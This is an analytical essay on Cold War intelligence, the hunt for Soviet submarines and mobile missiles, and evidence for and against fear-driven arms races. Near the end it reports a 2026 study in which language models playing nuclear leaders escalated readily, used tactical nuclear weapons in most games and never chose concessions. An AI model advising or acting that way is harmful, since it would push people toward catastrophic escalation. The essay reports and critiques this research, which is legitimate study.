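At the Geneva summit on 21 July 1955, Eisenhower proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union exchange plans of their military installations and allow each other to photograph them from the air. Khrushchev told him the same day that this was plainly a way to spy. Eisenhower said years later that he had expected a refusal. At the time of the summit, the U-2 was within two weeks of its first flight.

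The offer, which became known as Open Skies, was less even than it sounded. Soviet officials could already learn a great deal about American bases from maps, newspapers and Congress, so the Soviet Union would have given up far more secrecy. Eight days before the proposal, Soviet bombers had flown over Moscow in the display that started American fears of a bomber gap. A few inspection flights over Soviet airfields would have shown how small the fleet was. Refusing the flights denied the United States information for targeting and spared the Soviet Union embarrassment, but it also meant American analysts could still believe there were hundreds of bombers.

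By the autumn of 1961 the Soviet Union had lost that protection. On 25 September, four days after the new estimate, the columnist Joseph Alsop reported in The Washington Post that officials had cut their maximum estimate of Soviet ICBMs from around 200 to well under 50. Alsop had been one of the most vocal people warning of a missile gap.

Roswell Gilpatric, the deputy defense secretary, made the point official on 21 October in a speech to business leaders at Hot Springs, Virginia. He described American forces, including 600 heavy bombers and six Polaris submarines with 96 missiles, but did not say how many missiles the Soviet Union had. He said that even after a Soviet surprise attack, the United States could strike back with at least as much as the Soviet Union could deliver by attacking first. He added that the Iron Curtain was not so impenetrable that Americans had to take the Kremlin's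 boasts at face value.

Khrushchev had been threatening Western rights in Berlin, and his threats depended on American fear of his missiles. Kennedy's government used the speech to expose the bluff, which might make him more careful and would reassure the allies. Soviet leaders had always known how few ICBMs they had. From the speech they learned that Washington knew too, and that it might know where the missiles were.

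The Soviets would have been more worried if they had known about a plan circulating in the White House. In early September, Carl Kaysen, an aide there, had outlined a small surprise attack on Soviet bomber bases and missile sites. The attack seemed conceivable because the new intelligence, which had eased American fears of a Soviet first strike, also showed how few targets there were, most of them unprotected and slow to respond. Kennedy never adopted the plan.

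### Did the exposure help send missiles to Cuba?

In May 1962 Khrushchev decided to put nuclear missiles in Cuba. The plan called for 40 launchers, 24 for missiles with a range of about 2,000 kilometres and 16 for missiles that could fly roughly twice as far. The Soviet Union had 38 ICBM launchers by mid-1962, so the deployment would have about doubled the number of its land-based launchers that could hit the United States. The deployment was also quick, because the Soviet Union had far more medium-range missiles than ICBMs.

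Roger Hilsman, who ran the State Department's intelligence bureau at the time, later argued that the American disclosures helped lead Khrushchev to put missiles in Cuba. In his view, once Washington stopped believing in missiles Khrushchev did not have, Khrushchev needed a real substitute, and missiles in Cuba could provide one years before his new ICBMs would be available in large numbers. Khrushchev's memoirs give this view some support. He wrote that the missiles would protect Cuba and also even out the balance of power.

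A serious rival explanation is that Khrushchev put missiles in Cuba to protect it. The United States had backed an invasion by Cuban exiles at the Bay of Pigs in April 1961, and afterwards it ran a secret campaign of sabotage against Fidel Castro's government. Khrushchev also resented the American missiles in Turkey, which were becoming operational in the spring of 1962. His decision came seven months after Gilpatric's speech, and the Soviet Union would have been behind in ICBMs even without the speech.

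Soviet inferiority probably mattered more than the speech that announced it, which was at most one cause among several. But inferiority is easier to tolerate when the enemy does not know about it, and Khrushchev had tolerated it for four years. Keeping quiet might not have helped for long, since Alsop's column had already revealed the main finding.

### From counting missiles to aiming at them

The satellite had shown how to destroy the Soviet missiles as well as how few there were, and the September 1961 estimate also contained the beginnings of a target list. It described the Soviet complexes as "highly vulnerable to attack", with no hardening and only three or four nautical miles between each pair of pads at Yur'ya.

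The Soviet Union responded in the 1960s by building many more launchers, placing them in hardened silos and shortening the time it needed to fire. Most Western analysts thought nobody could find Soviet submarines and mobile launchers in time to attack them. In *Stalking the Secure Second Strike*, Long and Green use declassified records and officials' recollections to argue that the United States became much better at tracking both than outsiders believed. They take no position on whether an American first strike would have worked at any particular date, since that also depended on silo hardness, Soviet readiness to launch and other factors.

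Analysts had underestimated American intelligence before. After the Second World War, the US Air Force questioned more than 300,000 people returning from the Soviet Union, including prisoners of war and German scientists, and drew detailed maps from what they said. Many researchers at the RAND Corporation were unaware of this and assumed in the 1950s that the United States did not know where Soviet bomber bases were. Andrew Marshall, one of the few at RAND who knew, complained in 1960 that his colleagues were embarrassing themselves in front of Air Force audiences. He thought Soviet bombers were easy targets because crews needed six to eight hours just to load them.

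#### Submarines

The hunt for submarines relied on sound. As depth increases, sound first slows because the water gets colder, then speeds up because the pressure rises. Sound waves bend towards the layer where they travel slowest, so some stay trapped there and can cross hundreds of miles with little loss. The United States laid a network of underwater microphones, called SOSUS, to listen in this layer.

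SOSUS could give only a rough position, so aircraft and quiet American submarines then searched the area and tracked the Soviet submarine. Early Soviet submarine missiles had a short range, so to threaten the United States, the boats had to come out past Greenland, Iceland and Britain, where the Americans were listening. Some American submarines followed a Soviet boat for its entire patrol, so closely that in 1970 they collided with Soviet submarines at least three times.

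In the 1970s the Soviet Union introduced Delta-class submarines, whose missiles could reach the United States from waters near home. Soviet ships and aircraft could protect the submarines in these "bastions", where sound did not carry as far because the water was shallow. According to Long and Green, intelligence from a spy ring inside the US Navy influenced Soviet behaviour, which suggests that Moscow took the American threat seriously.

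The Americans used other means to track Soviet missile submarines in the bastions. They towed long lines of sensitive microphones behind ships, developed smaller sets that they could lay quickly, and reportedly tapped Soviet naval cables in the Barents Sea and the Sea of Okhotsk. Admiral David Jeremiah, who commanded the Pacific Fleet in the mid-1980s, recalled knowing exactly where the Soviet missile submarines were and having American submarines trailing those at sea.

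He was describing the success of his own service, and much of the evidence that could confirm his account is still secret. Following submarines in peacetime is also easier than sinking them all at once in a war, when one surviving submarine could destroy many cities. The record is strongest for the older boats in the Atlantic.

#### Mobile missiles

The Soviet Union deployed the SS-25, a lorry-mounted ICBM, in 1985. That July, President Reagan ordered an urgent programme to attack such "relocatable targets". According to a National Security Agency history, the standard was to destroy at least 50 to 75 percent of the force.

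An SS-25 travelled with a command vehicle, a fuel tanker, a supply vehicle and guards, whose crews might talk to each other and to headquarters by radio. If several satellites picked up the same transmission, analysts could work out where it came from, but only to within several kilometres. Reading the messages could give a much more precise location. If a crew reported reaching a numbered launching site, and analysts had already matched that number to a clearing in a forest, they would know where the crew was. Matching numbers to sites took years of watching before a crisis.

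A mobile launcher could also move before the warheads arrived. By 1988 the Air Force had found a way to give ten Minuteman missiles new targets in just under 12 minutes. If the missiles then flew for 30 minutes and the launcher moved at 40 kilometres an hour, it could be 28 kilometres from where it was last seen when they arrived. If it could have gone in any direction, it might be anywhere in an area of about 2,500 square kilometres. An attacker whose warheads each destroyed launchers within 4 kilometres would need roughly 50 of them for that one target. But an SS-25 weighed more than 100 tons and could not easily leave the road. If it had to stay on a single road, seven warheads would cover everywhere it could have reached.

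The Survivable Adaptive Planning Experiment, a U.S. research project of the late 1980s, tried to shorten the planning with artificial intelligence. Geist and Lohn explain that it used expert systems, programs that apply rules drawn from human specialists, to turn reconnaissance data into plans for nuclear attacks on mobile missiles. Crews in B-2 stealth bombers would have carried out the plans, and the programs would not have controlled any weapons. Geist and Lohn think the project and the systems planned around it would have seriously threatened the Soviet arsenal if completed, but the Cold War ended first.

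| Part of the hunt | Position when the Soviet Union dissolved in 1991 |
|---|---|
| Intercepting missile units' radio messages | In use, with some reported success; most details still secret |
| A stealthy drone to watch launchers continuously | Never entered service |
| Faster retargeting of Minuteman | Studied; the full upgrade came later in the 1990s |
| Survivable Adaptive Planning Experiment | Research |
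| B-2 bomber | In flight tests since 1989 |

An internal Pentagon report from 1986 tempers the more optimistic accounts. Douglass passed it to the president's national security adviser in *Relocatable Targets*, noting that senior defence officials were privately embarrassed by how vague it was. The report described the American ability to attack mobile targets as "limited" and offered no quick fix. One immediate measure was to send B-52 bombers over known SS-25 areas in daylight so that their crews could look for the missiles. The Air Force had also practised by searching for American Pershing II launchers on manoeuvres.

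The report dates from the year after the SS-25 appeared, so the United States may have improved considerably by 1991. But Long and Green's own evidence for success against mobile missiles is thin. The National Security Agency's history devotes two pages to the subject, and censors blacked out both. A Russian officer wrote that American satellites had located Soviet missile trains in the 1980s by their radio signals, but he cited the Western press as his source.

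The sceptics' best example is the 1991 Gulf War, when American aircraft flew about 1,500 missions against Iraq's mobile Scud launchers without one confirmed kill. Long and Green answer that the Americans had not mapped the Scuds' hiding places beforehand, that Iraqi crews avoided radio by using landlines and couriers, and that a nuclear warhead does not need as precise a target location as a conventional bomb. These points are fair, but they also show how much tracking mobile launchers depends on the other side's habits, which that side can change.

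### What Moscow feared

Soviet planners had some reason to fear a disarming attack, although American forces in the 1980s could not have counted on carrying one out, at least not against the mobile missiles. Long and Green cite a report that American eavesdroppers had found a weakness that would have let the United States block orders from the Soviet high command to its missile forces, submarines and bombers. The Soviet Union apparently corrected it. If the report is true, Perimeter, the system for ordering retaliation after the leaders' deaths, addressed a danger that was real for a time.

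Soviet intelligence gathering added to Moscow's alarm. In 1981 the KGB and military intelligence began an operation called RYaN to look for signs of a surprise nuclear attack. Officers abroad had to report signs such as lights burning late in government ministries and unusual blood drives. Many doubted that an attack was coming, but they sent in the reports because Moscow had asked for them. A secret American review completed in 1990 also described a KGB computer model that compared the power of the two countries, with the United States set at 100. Its users wanted the Soviet score to be at least 60, but by 1984 it had fallen to 45.

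The two sides reacted differently partly because they were looking for different things. Corona photographed whole regions, so analysts could treat a picture of empty forest as evidence against a hidden missile base. Officers assigned to RYaN collected only signs of danger, so a ministry with dark windows did not count as evidence that no attack was coming. The Soviet Union had its own photographic satellites from 1962, and its analysts could count American silos well enough from the pictures, but they could not tell from them whether anyone in Washington meant to fire first.

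Around 2000, according to Geist and Lohn, Russia expected to rely on mobile ICBMs and scrap its large silo-based ones. It seems to have changed its mind as it grew more worried that the United States could find the mobile missiles, and it began developing the Sarmat, a new heavy silo-based missile. Silos are easy to find, so Russia planned to protect them with an active defence called Mozyr', which would make incoming warheads explode a short distance away. Russia also came to rely more on launching its missiles while an attack was under way. That would leave its leaders only minutes to decide, and a false alarm could then start a war.

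### Soviet satellites over American ships

At sea the Americans were the ones who felt watched. In the 1970s the Soviet Union began regularly using two kinds of ocean-surveillance satellite. One detected radar and radio signals from American ships. The other carried its own radar, powered by a small nuclear reactor, and could find a large ship that was not transmitting. The radar satellites flew low because a radar echo weakens very quickly with distance, and they used reactors because drag on large solar panels would have brought them down at that height. In January 1978 one of them, Kosmos 954, fell out of orbit and scattered radioactive debris over northern Canada.

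Soviet commanders wanted their ocean-surveillance satellites for defence. American aircraft carriers could launch nuclear strikes on Soviet territory, and Soviet submarines and bombers carried long-range missiles to sink the carriers but had to know where to find them. The US Navy saw the same satellites as the first step in an attack on its fleet. Two days before he left office in January 1977, President Gerald Ford ordered the development of an anti-satellite weapon, and the Soviet ocean-surveillance satellites were among the main reasons. The Soviet Union had also resumed tests of its own anti-satellite weapon the year before.

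The American weapon was a small missile that an F-15 fired while climbing steeply. In September 1985 it destroyed an old American research satellite. Congress then barred further tests against objects in space, and the Air Force cancelled the programme in 1988. By then its tests had already prompted the Soviet Kontakt rocket. Precautions had led from aircraft carriers to satellites, then to a missile that could shoot the satellites down, and then to a Soviet copy of the idea.

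The satellites were less of a threat in practice than in theory. Each radar satellite lasted only a few months, and the Soviet Union often had no more than one or two working. A carrier moving at 30 knots could be more than 50 kilometres from where a satellite had detected it an hour earlier. But the satellites did work, and in a war the Navy could not have assumed that they would miss its ships. The United States also used satellites to locate ships by their radio signals, so the Navy knew from experience what the method could do.

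### The Navy's fear for its own submarines

The US Navy had followed Soviet submarines for whole patrols, which made it worry that someone might one day do the same to its own missile submarines. From around 1970 it ran a permanent research programme to find out how an enemy might detect them, so that it could respond before an enemy succeeded.

The Soviet Union was well behind in detecting submarines by sound, so Americans turned their attention to methods that did not use sound. A moving submarine leaves a wake and stirs up layers of water at different temperatures. It may also leave faint chemical or radioactive traces. In 1978, radar images from Seasat, a NASA research satellite, showed patterns on the sea surface caused by waves deep below. If radar could reveal these natural waves, it might also reveal those made by a submarine. Soviet scientists worked on several such methods, and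 some Soviet attack submarines carried sensors for detecting wakes.

Nobody has publicly shown that any of this worked well enough to find American missile submarines reliably in the open ocean. Natural waves, currents and plankton produce many similar signals. The Navy said in the 1980s that it knew of no case in which the Soviets had managed to trail one of its missile submarines on patrol.

Douglass noticed the same unevenness in how American analysts judged land-based missiles. They rated Soviet mobile missiles as very likely to survive an attack and similar American ones as unlikely to. Some of the difference may have been justified, since mobile missiles were harder to hide in an open society. But each side also knew all the weaknesses of its own forces and could only guess at the other's.

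The United States developed the Trident missile partly as a hedge against possible improvements in Soviet submarine detection. Trident entered service in 1979 and could fly about 7,400 kilometres, compared with roughly 4,600 for its predecessor, which gave each submarine several times as much ocean to hide in. The longer-range missiles on the Delta class had given Soviet submarines a similar freedom several years earlier, when American submarines were in fact following them.

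## Whether fear explains arms building better than other causes

Trident protected American submarines against detection methods that nobody had shown to work. The Navy also had other reasons to want Trident, which gave it a new missile and later a much larger submarine to carry it. Much of the Cold War record is similarly ambiguous, because several causes can lead to the same weapon. The causes are easier to tell apart when a feared capability turns out not to exist, because each explanation then leads to a different prediction about the countermeasure.

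| Explanation | Prediction once the state learns that the capability does not exist |
|---|---|
| Fear of a perceived capability | The state cuts or cancels the countermeasure, unless it is too late to stop |
| Accurate perception of a real threat | There should be no countermeasure to cancel |
| Ambition | The programme continues, because the aim was superiority |
| Service and industrial interests | The programme continues with a new justification |
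| Technical momentum | The programme continues for as long as the engineering goes well |

Fear explains the Soviet response to SDI fairly well. Soviet leaders paid for studies and prototypes and let most of them lapse when no American defence appeared, although by then they were also short of money. Fear explains Minuteman and MIRV less well, since both continued after the fears that had sped them up had faded. They may have continued because a real danger replaced the imagined one, as the Soviet missile force grew very quickly in the late 1960s.

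### Wohlstetter's 51 forecasts

American officials had not expected that growth. Albert Wohlstetter used their mistake to argue against the theory that exaggerated fear drives arms races. According to that theory, American officials overestimate Soviet forces, plan for something even worse, and buy weapons that the Soviet Union then has to respond to.

Wohlstetter (1974), in *Is There A Strategic Arms Race?*, checked whether the officials had overestimated. He compared the long-range forecasts of Soviet missiles and bombers in the defense secretary's annual reports to Congress, from 1962 onwards, with what the Soviet Union had deployed by the date each forecast was for, up to mid-1972. He used these reports because the secretary relied on them to justify American weapons. The secretary had also said that his high figures exceeded the highest intelligence estimates, so any exaggeration should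 have shown up in those figures.

Each of the 51 forecasts gave a low and a high figure. The low figure never exceeded the number the Soviet Union deployed. The midpoint exceeded it twice, and the high figure nine times.

| Soviet weapon | Forecasts | High figure exceeded the real number | Average midpoint, as a share of the real number |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICBM launchers | 11 | 2 | 67% |
| Submarine missiles | 15 | 3 | 74% |
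| Heavy bombers | 14 | 2 | 91% |
| Medium bombers | 11 | 2 | 77% |

These averages understate the forecasters' errors, because many of the launchers in each total were already standing or under construction when the forecast was made. Suppose the Soviet Union has built or begun 700 launchers, the forecast is 850 and the real number is 1,150. The forecast is 26% too low, but it allowed for only 150 new launchers when the Soviet Union added 450. Wohlstetter compared only the new launchers and found that the Soviet Union added about three times as many ICBM launchers as the midpoints implied, and about twice as many submarine missiles.

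He thought the embarrassment of the missile gap had pushed officials from overestimating Soviet missile forces towards underestimating them. Many Americans also believed that about 200 missiles were enough to deter an attack, and assumed that Soviet leaders agreed. When the Soviet force reached roughly that size in 1964 and 1965, McNamara said there was no sign that the Soviet Union wanted a force as large as the American one. By mid-1967 it had 570 ICBM launchers. Commentators then treated each pause in construction as the end of the build-up, though winter weather or preparations for a newer missile may have caused the pauses.

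Even in the missile gap, American officials overestimated only one kind of missile. According to Wohlstetter, they underestimated Soviet medium-range launchers for 1963 by roughly as much as they overestimated ICBMs. They had expected the Soviet Union to give priority to weapons that could reach the United States, but it gave priority to those aimed at Europe.

The 51 forecasts are weaker evidence than 51 independent forecasts would be, because they come from about ten annual reports that often predicted the same forces for the same years. One mistaken belief about Soviet aims could have made most of them wrong. They still show that American officials could underestimate a rival for a decade.

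### Falling budgets

The theory also implies that American spending should have risen, but Wohlstetter's *Rivals, But No "Race"* found that it fell. In 1974 dollars, the United States spent more than $19 billion on strategic forces in each of the three peak years between 1956 and 1961, and $6.77 billion in 1974. Soviet strategic spending rose fairly steadily over the same period, roughly in line with the Soviet economy. Wohlstetter argued that the two countries were hardly in a race, since their spending moved in opposite directions.

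He found a similar decline in destructive power. The area a bomb destroys grows more slowly than its explosive energy, roughly in proportion to the energy raised to the power of two-thirds:

*equivalent megatons = (yield in megatons)^(2/3)*

Eight one-megaton bombs therefore count for twice as much as one eight-megaton bomb. On this measure, American strategic forces in 1972 had little more than half the destructive power they had at their peak in about 1960.

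But this is a poor measure of what Soviet planners had to fear. The number of American offensive warheads rose by about half between 1958–1960 and 1972, while their average yield fell by more than three-quarters. Smaller, more accurate warheads could threaten more silos while destroying less total area.

The budget figures also fit the fear explanation better than Wohlstetter allowed. Spending was highest in the years of the bomber and missile gaps, and it fell after satellites showed that the missile gap did not exist. It kept falling while the Soviet Union overtook the United States in number of missiles, which a simple theory of fear cannot explain. Spending fell partly because missiles cost less to maintain than the huge bomber fleet they replaced. In 1956 the United States had nearly 1,500 B-47 medium bombers and their reconnaissance versions, and it later retired them all.

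Wohlstetter's more lasting point is that a high estimate of a rival's capabilities need not lead to more weapons. McNamara decided against a heavy missile defence because he thought the Soviet Union could easily overwhelm it. A low estimate can encourage spending by making a countermeasure look more useful than it is. Under the hedging rule, a larger threat increases the possible loss but may also reduce the share of it that a hedge can prevent.

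Wohlstetter also rejected the technical momentum explanation, that the armed services build whatever engineers can design. He listed weapons the United States had cancelled after spending heavily on them, including a nuclear-powered aircraft after ten years and the B-70 after nine. These cancellations rule out technical momentum as a general law, but they are weaker evidence against the milder claim that promising designs attract money for years before anyone asks what they are for.

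### What his critics said

Morton Halperin and Jeremy Stone replied in the same issue of Foreign Policy that nobody serious believed American officials always overestimated the Soviet Union. They argued that the errors followed a pattern in which Americans were slow to believe that the Soviet Union could make a technical breakthrough, then too quick to assume that it could mass-produce the result, and finally surprised at how long production continued. Wohlstetter had tested only the last of these errors.

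He had also counted launchers and ignored what the missiles could do. In 1970 Defense Secretary Melvin Laird warned that the Soviet Union might have its first MIRVs by mid-1971, but it was still testing them in 1974. A force with more missiles than expected, but fewer and less accurate warheads, might be either more dangerous or less dangerous than the one forecast.

Halperin and Stone also pointed to two forecasts that Wohlstetter had left out, about Soviet missile defences and Chinese ICBMs. In 1967 McNamara expected that China might test a long-range missile before the end of the year, and he used the prospect of a Chinese force in the mid-1970s to justify starting an American missile defence. By 1974 the Pentagon was predicting 20 to 30 Chinese ICBMs before the end of the decade. These cases are awkward for Wohlstetter because officials cited the exaggerated forecasts when they decided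 what to build.

Halperin and Stone's last objection was that officials can release only the most alarming parts of a moderate secret estimate, so the published parts may drive spending more than the full estimate does. The Pentagon had released Wohlstetter's own evidence in a similar way, declassifying the launcher forecasts but not the rest of the reports. Halperin and Stone requested the rest under the Freedom of Information Act.

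Paul Nitze broadly agreed with Wohlstetter but recalled an American forecast that was far too high. It predicted that the Soviet Union would deploy some 2,000 long-range missile interceptors and 6,000 to 8,000 short-range ones. The Soviet Union deployed fewer than 100 long-range interceptors and no identifiable short-range ones. Nitze argued that Soviet planners had given up the larger system because American MIRVs and decoys would have defeated it. If he was right, the forecast was reasonable and proved wrong because the United States countered the system. But Nitze offered no Soviet documents to support this, and the small deployment alone can't show whether American weapons led Soviet planners to drop a larger system or whether they never planned one.

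The columnist Joseph Alsop defended the fear of a missile gap. He wrote that in October 1960 about 30% of the intelligence community still expected one, and compared doing nothing to playing Russian roulette with three of ten chambers loaded. His comparison treats the share of analysts who believed in the gap as the probability that it existed. Even if the true chance had been much lower, some precautions would have been worth paying for.

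### Threats that governments missed

The breakthroughs that Halperin and Stone had in mind began with the atomic bomb. In the summer of 1949 the CIA thought the Soviet Union would most probably test one in mid-1953, and in mid-1950 at the earliest. The Soviet Union tested its first on 29 August 1949, and an American aircraft collected radioactive debris a few days later. The underestimate left the United States less time to think about its response, and the shock strengthened the case for a bigger weapon. In January 1950 President Truman ordered work on the hydrogen bomb to continue.

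Underestimating Soviet rockets cost the United States money more directly. In the early 1950s it began a huge programme of radars, fighters and anti-aircraft missiles to defend against bombers. The studies behind the programme assumed that these defences would not have to face ICBMs before the late 1960s. The ICBM arrived almost a decade earlier, and most of the system was useless against it. By Wohlstetter's figures, the number of American air-defence aircraft and missiles fell from more than 8,000 in 1959 to less than a seventh of that in 1972.

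Biological weapons are a harder case, because laboratories that make them can look like vaccine laboratories. President Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme in 1969, and in 1972 the Soviet Union signed a treaty banning such weapons. It then secretly expanded its own programme, which came to employ tens of thousands of people. In April 1979 anthrax from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk killed at least 66 people. American officials suspected the laboratory, but the Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, and some Western scientists believed that explanation. The West learned the scale of the programme only after Vladimir Pasechnik, one of its senior scientists, defected to Britain in 1989.

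The mistake left a vulnerability that was never tested, because the Soviet Union never used these weapons in war. American restraint also failed to produce Soviet restraint. Fear may have contributed on the Soviet side, since former Soviet scientists said they had assumed that the United States was still running a secret programme. They were wrong, but their government had also been willing to break a treaty it had just signed.

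Underestimating a rival once can lead analysts to overestimate it later. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors found that Iraq had been much closer to a nuclear weapon than Western intelligence had believed. Analysts who remembered that failure were less willing in 2002 to treat a lack of evidence as a sign that Iraq had disarmed.

### The case against action and reaction

Trachtenberg and colleagues make a similar argument in a 2021 study of American nuclear policy from the late 1960s to the time of writing. Its publisher, the National Institute for Public Policy, is a research organisation in Virginia that supports new American nuclear weapons and missile defences. The study's stated aim is to answer people who oppose those programmes on the grounds that they might start an arms race. It draws partly on interviews with former officials, many of whom had worked on American nuclear policy and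 had reason to defend it.

Trachtenberg and colleagues accept that the United States and the Soviet Union took account of each other's weapons, but reject the idea that American programmes set the pace of the arms race and that the Soviet Union would have held back if the United States had. They found no evidence that American restraint produced Soviet restraint. Several of the former officials cited Harold Brown, President Carter's defense secretary, who told Congress in 1979 that "when we build, they build; when we cut, they build". Another former official, Franklin Miller, pointed out that the United States later removed the multiple warheads from its land-based missiles and Moscow did not.

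Brown's remark is hard to interpret. Missiles take years to develop and build, so Soviet missiles that entered service while the United States was cutting back could still have been a response to the American build-up of the early 1960s. Restraint by a country that is already far ahead may also do little to reassure a rival.

The older research that the study quotes supports a more limited conclusion. A 1995 report for the Pentagon, based partly on interviews with former Soviet officials, concluded that the Soviet Union responded to American advances in technology, but built so many weapons mainly because its defence industry needed steady production. This supports the industrial explanation at least as much as the one based on Soviet ambition. An official history completed in 1981 found "complex patterns of mutual influence" and warned against any general rule, whether about action and reaction,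 Soviet designs or the momentum of technology.

Wohlstetter's own evidence includes a reaction of the same kind. He explained the American shift from bombs dropped by aircraft to missiles largely as a response to growing Soviet air defences. The United States changed what it bought without spending more, so the size of its budget alone would not show this effect of fear.

### What spending figures can show

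Most statistical tests have looked at the size of the budget. In a simple version, a researcher asks whether last year's Soviet spending helps to predict this year's American spending, once last year's American spending is taken into account:

*US spending this year = a + b × US spending last year + c × Soviet spending last year*

If bureaucratic habit drives spending, *b* should be large and *c* close to zero. If fear of the rival drives it, *c* should be clearly above zero. The researcher then repeats the test with the countries reversed.

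Tests on annual American and Soviet military spending have generally found strong inertia and little reliable sign of reaction, which is why Smith's review, discussed earlier, gave Richardson's model only limited support. Richard Foster of the Stanford Research Institute had reached a similar view without a formal test. In work quoted by Trachtenberg and colleagues, he saw only a vague correlation between changes in the two countries' defence budgets. In 1969 he put Soviet strategic spending at $16–18 billion a year and rising, and American spending at $8–9 billion and falling. If the two were related in those years, the relationship was the opposite of a spiral, in which increases by one side lead to increases by the other.

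These tests could easily miss a real effect, though. With 25 years of data, a correlation must be at least about 0.4 for a researcher to confidently distinguish it from chance. If the true correlation were 0.3, such a test would miss it about seven times in ten.

The Soviet figures are also poor. The Soviet Union did not publish its real military budget, so the CIA estimated what its forces would have cost. In 1976 the agency roughly doubled its estimate of the share of the Soviet economy that went to defence, mainly because it had learned more about Soviet prices, although the number of Soviet weapons had hardly changed. A test that used the revised figures for earlier years would assume that American planners reacted to numbers they had never seen.

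Timing is another difficulty, because governments arm against forecasts and may react before a rival spends or at the same time. In 1988 John Williams and Michael McGinnis argued that two well-informed governments would anticipate each other, so the usual tests, which look for a delayed reaction, would find none. That could explain the weak results, but the two countries' spending could also move together because of an outside cause, such as a crisis that alarms both.

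### Experiments on people

An experiment can change what people believe about a rival while keeping everything else the same, which is impossible with the historical record. Horowitz (2016), in *Public opinion and the politics of the killer robots debate*, did this with autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision. He found that Americans were significantly more willing to develop such weapons when they feared that other countries or armed groups were developing them. In *Public Attitude Toward Autonomous Weapons Systems*, an article in the student newspaper The Colgate Maroon-News, he said that people's moral doubts went away once adversaries already had the technology.

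Horowitz was responding to a 2013 survey by the political scientist Charli Carpenter, in which a majority of Americans opposed autonomous weapons. Carpenter criticised his study in *How not to measure the public conscience* (2016), pointing out that most military personnel in her survey were also opposed and that people who were unsure leaned towards caution. The two results are compatible, because people may dislike a weapon in general and still want it if they think an enemy will have it. But Horowitz's respondents did not have to pay for the weapon or consider how the enemy would respond, so his experiment measures only the first impulse to arm.

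Kertzer, Brutger and Quek (2024), in *Perspective Taking and the Security Dilemma*, ran matching survey experiments in China and the United States. They found signs of security-dilemma thinking in both countries, especially among Chinese respondents. People failed to realise how their own side's defensive actions looked to the other. Asking them to take the other side's perspective often shifted their policy preferences towards escalation. Someone who imagines the rival's point of view may conclude that the rival is frightened, or that it is hostile and about to act.

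In a monograph on how Americans perceive China, Abbe (2026) similarly concludes that trying harder to see the other side's point of view can make a conflict worse, because American observers tend to assume that others think as they do, while Chinese observers tend to see the United States as an adversary.

The public does not choose weapons, but the leaders who do may not be very different. Kertzer (2022) compared 162 paired experimental results from political elites and ordinary citizens and concluded that scholars had exaggerated the gap between them. In separate experiments, he and colleagues found that groups were as prone as individuals to several biases that favour hawkish choices. Groups also began with higher estimates of an adversary's resolve than individuals did, and changed their minds less when given new information. An agency that starts with a high estimate of a rival might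 likewise be slow to lower it.

Vulnerability may not be the main source of fear. *The Damocles Delusion* reports that a sense of power made people see greater threats, based on experiments in the United States and China and evidence from Russian elites and Cold War documents. Powerful people relied more on instinct when they judged danger. If this holds for governments, a state could become more fearful as it grows stronger, which the vulnerability explanation would not predict.

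### Simulated crises between language models

Kenneth Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) used language models instead of people. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear powers in 21 games totalling 329 turns. On each turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time. Occasionally the program replaced a model's choice with a more aggressive one and told only that model that the change was an accident.

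The models escalated readily, and at least one side made nuclear threats or preparations in every game. Each model played 14 games, counting each game against itself twice. Claude used tactical nuclear weapons in 86% of its games, Gemini in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%. After a nuclear move, the opponent backed down only 25% of the time. No model chose any of the eight options for making a concession.

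Some of the models' text resembled security dilemma theory. In a game about fear of a first strike, Claude wrote that each side might be mistaking the other's defensive preparations for an attack, and it chose to de-escalate. In another game, it described a dangerous spiral and then escalated sharply. GPT-5.2 underestimated its opponents' aggression on average, while Gemini overestimated it.

These results show very little about why states build weapons. The models started with fixed arsenals and could not add to them, so no arms race could develop. Payne's instructions gave them risk-tolerant leaders, rising and declining powers and, in 12 games, a deadline. GPT-5.2 won none of its games without a deadline and 75% of those with one, which suggests that the results depended heavily on the scenario. The deadlines also came with different stories, so Payne could not fully separate their effect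 from that of the rest of the scenario.

Language models are also trained on large collections of text, which probably include the books on deterrence and misperception whose ideas Payne was looking for. A model that writes about spirals of fear may be repeating those theories, so its behaviour is not independent evidence that they are true. The models did not face a budget, a legislature or a rival military service either. The simulations are better evidence of how these three models might behave if a government asked them for advice.

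## AI and the search for hidden nuclear forces

Payne's simulations concern the advice AI might give leaders in a nuclear crisis, but AI might also affect which weapons those leaders have left. Programs that search images and other sensor data could help a state find its rival's submarines and mobile launchers. The rival might start preparing for this long before any program can do it.

### The 2017 workshops

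In 2018 Geist and Lohn examined this danger, building on earlier research into how to find and target mobile launchers. Their study came out of three workshops that RAND held in May and June 2017, in Santa Monica, San Francisco and Arlington, Virginia. At each one, 15 to 19 people, most of them specialists in nuclear weapons, AI or both, discussed how AI might affect nuclear deterrence by 2040.

Most participants thought AI could badly weaken deterrence, but they disagreed about how. In San Francisco, a group of mainly nuclear specialists concluded that AI could let a state track and target its rival's retaliatory forces. A second group disagreed. It included a prominent expert on generative adversarial networks, in which one program learns to make fakes while another learns to spot them, so the fakes become more realistic. This group argued that an opponent can fool most programs that learn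 from data, and that states would use this weakness to hide their launchers.

Geist and Lohn named three camps. "Complacents" thought even advanced AI would fail to find hidden nuclear forces, because it would have too little data and no reliable way to recognise decoys. "Alarmists" feared programs that barely worked, since these could frighten a rival and then fail in use. "Subversionists" expected each side to attack the other's programs, which could be stabilising or destabilising. A state that trusts its own deceptions may stop worrying about its launchers, but one that thinks it can blind its rival's warning system may be tempted to strike first.

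The alarmists' view explains why Geist and Lohn thought a tracking system only had to be seen as capable. A state that expects to lose its second-strike force has reason to fire early in a crisis and to build more weapons in peacetime. Geist and Lohn added that a system that nearly works might be more dangerous than one that does. A tracking system's owner could also gain without attacking, since a rival that feared for its missiles might give way in a dispute even if the system was useless.

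These opinions came from a few dozen people. Geist and Lohn acknowledged that the AI engineers who came were probably more interested in safety than most of their colleagues, so the meetings may have included too few complacents.

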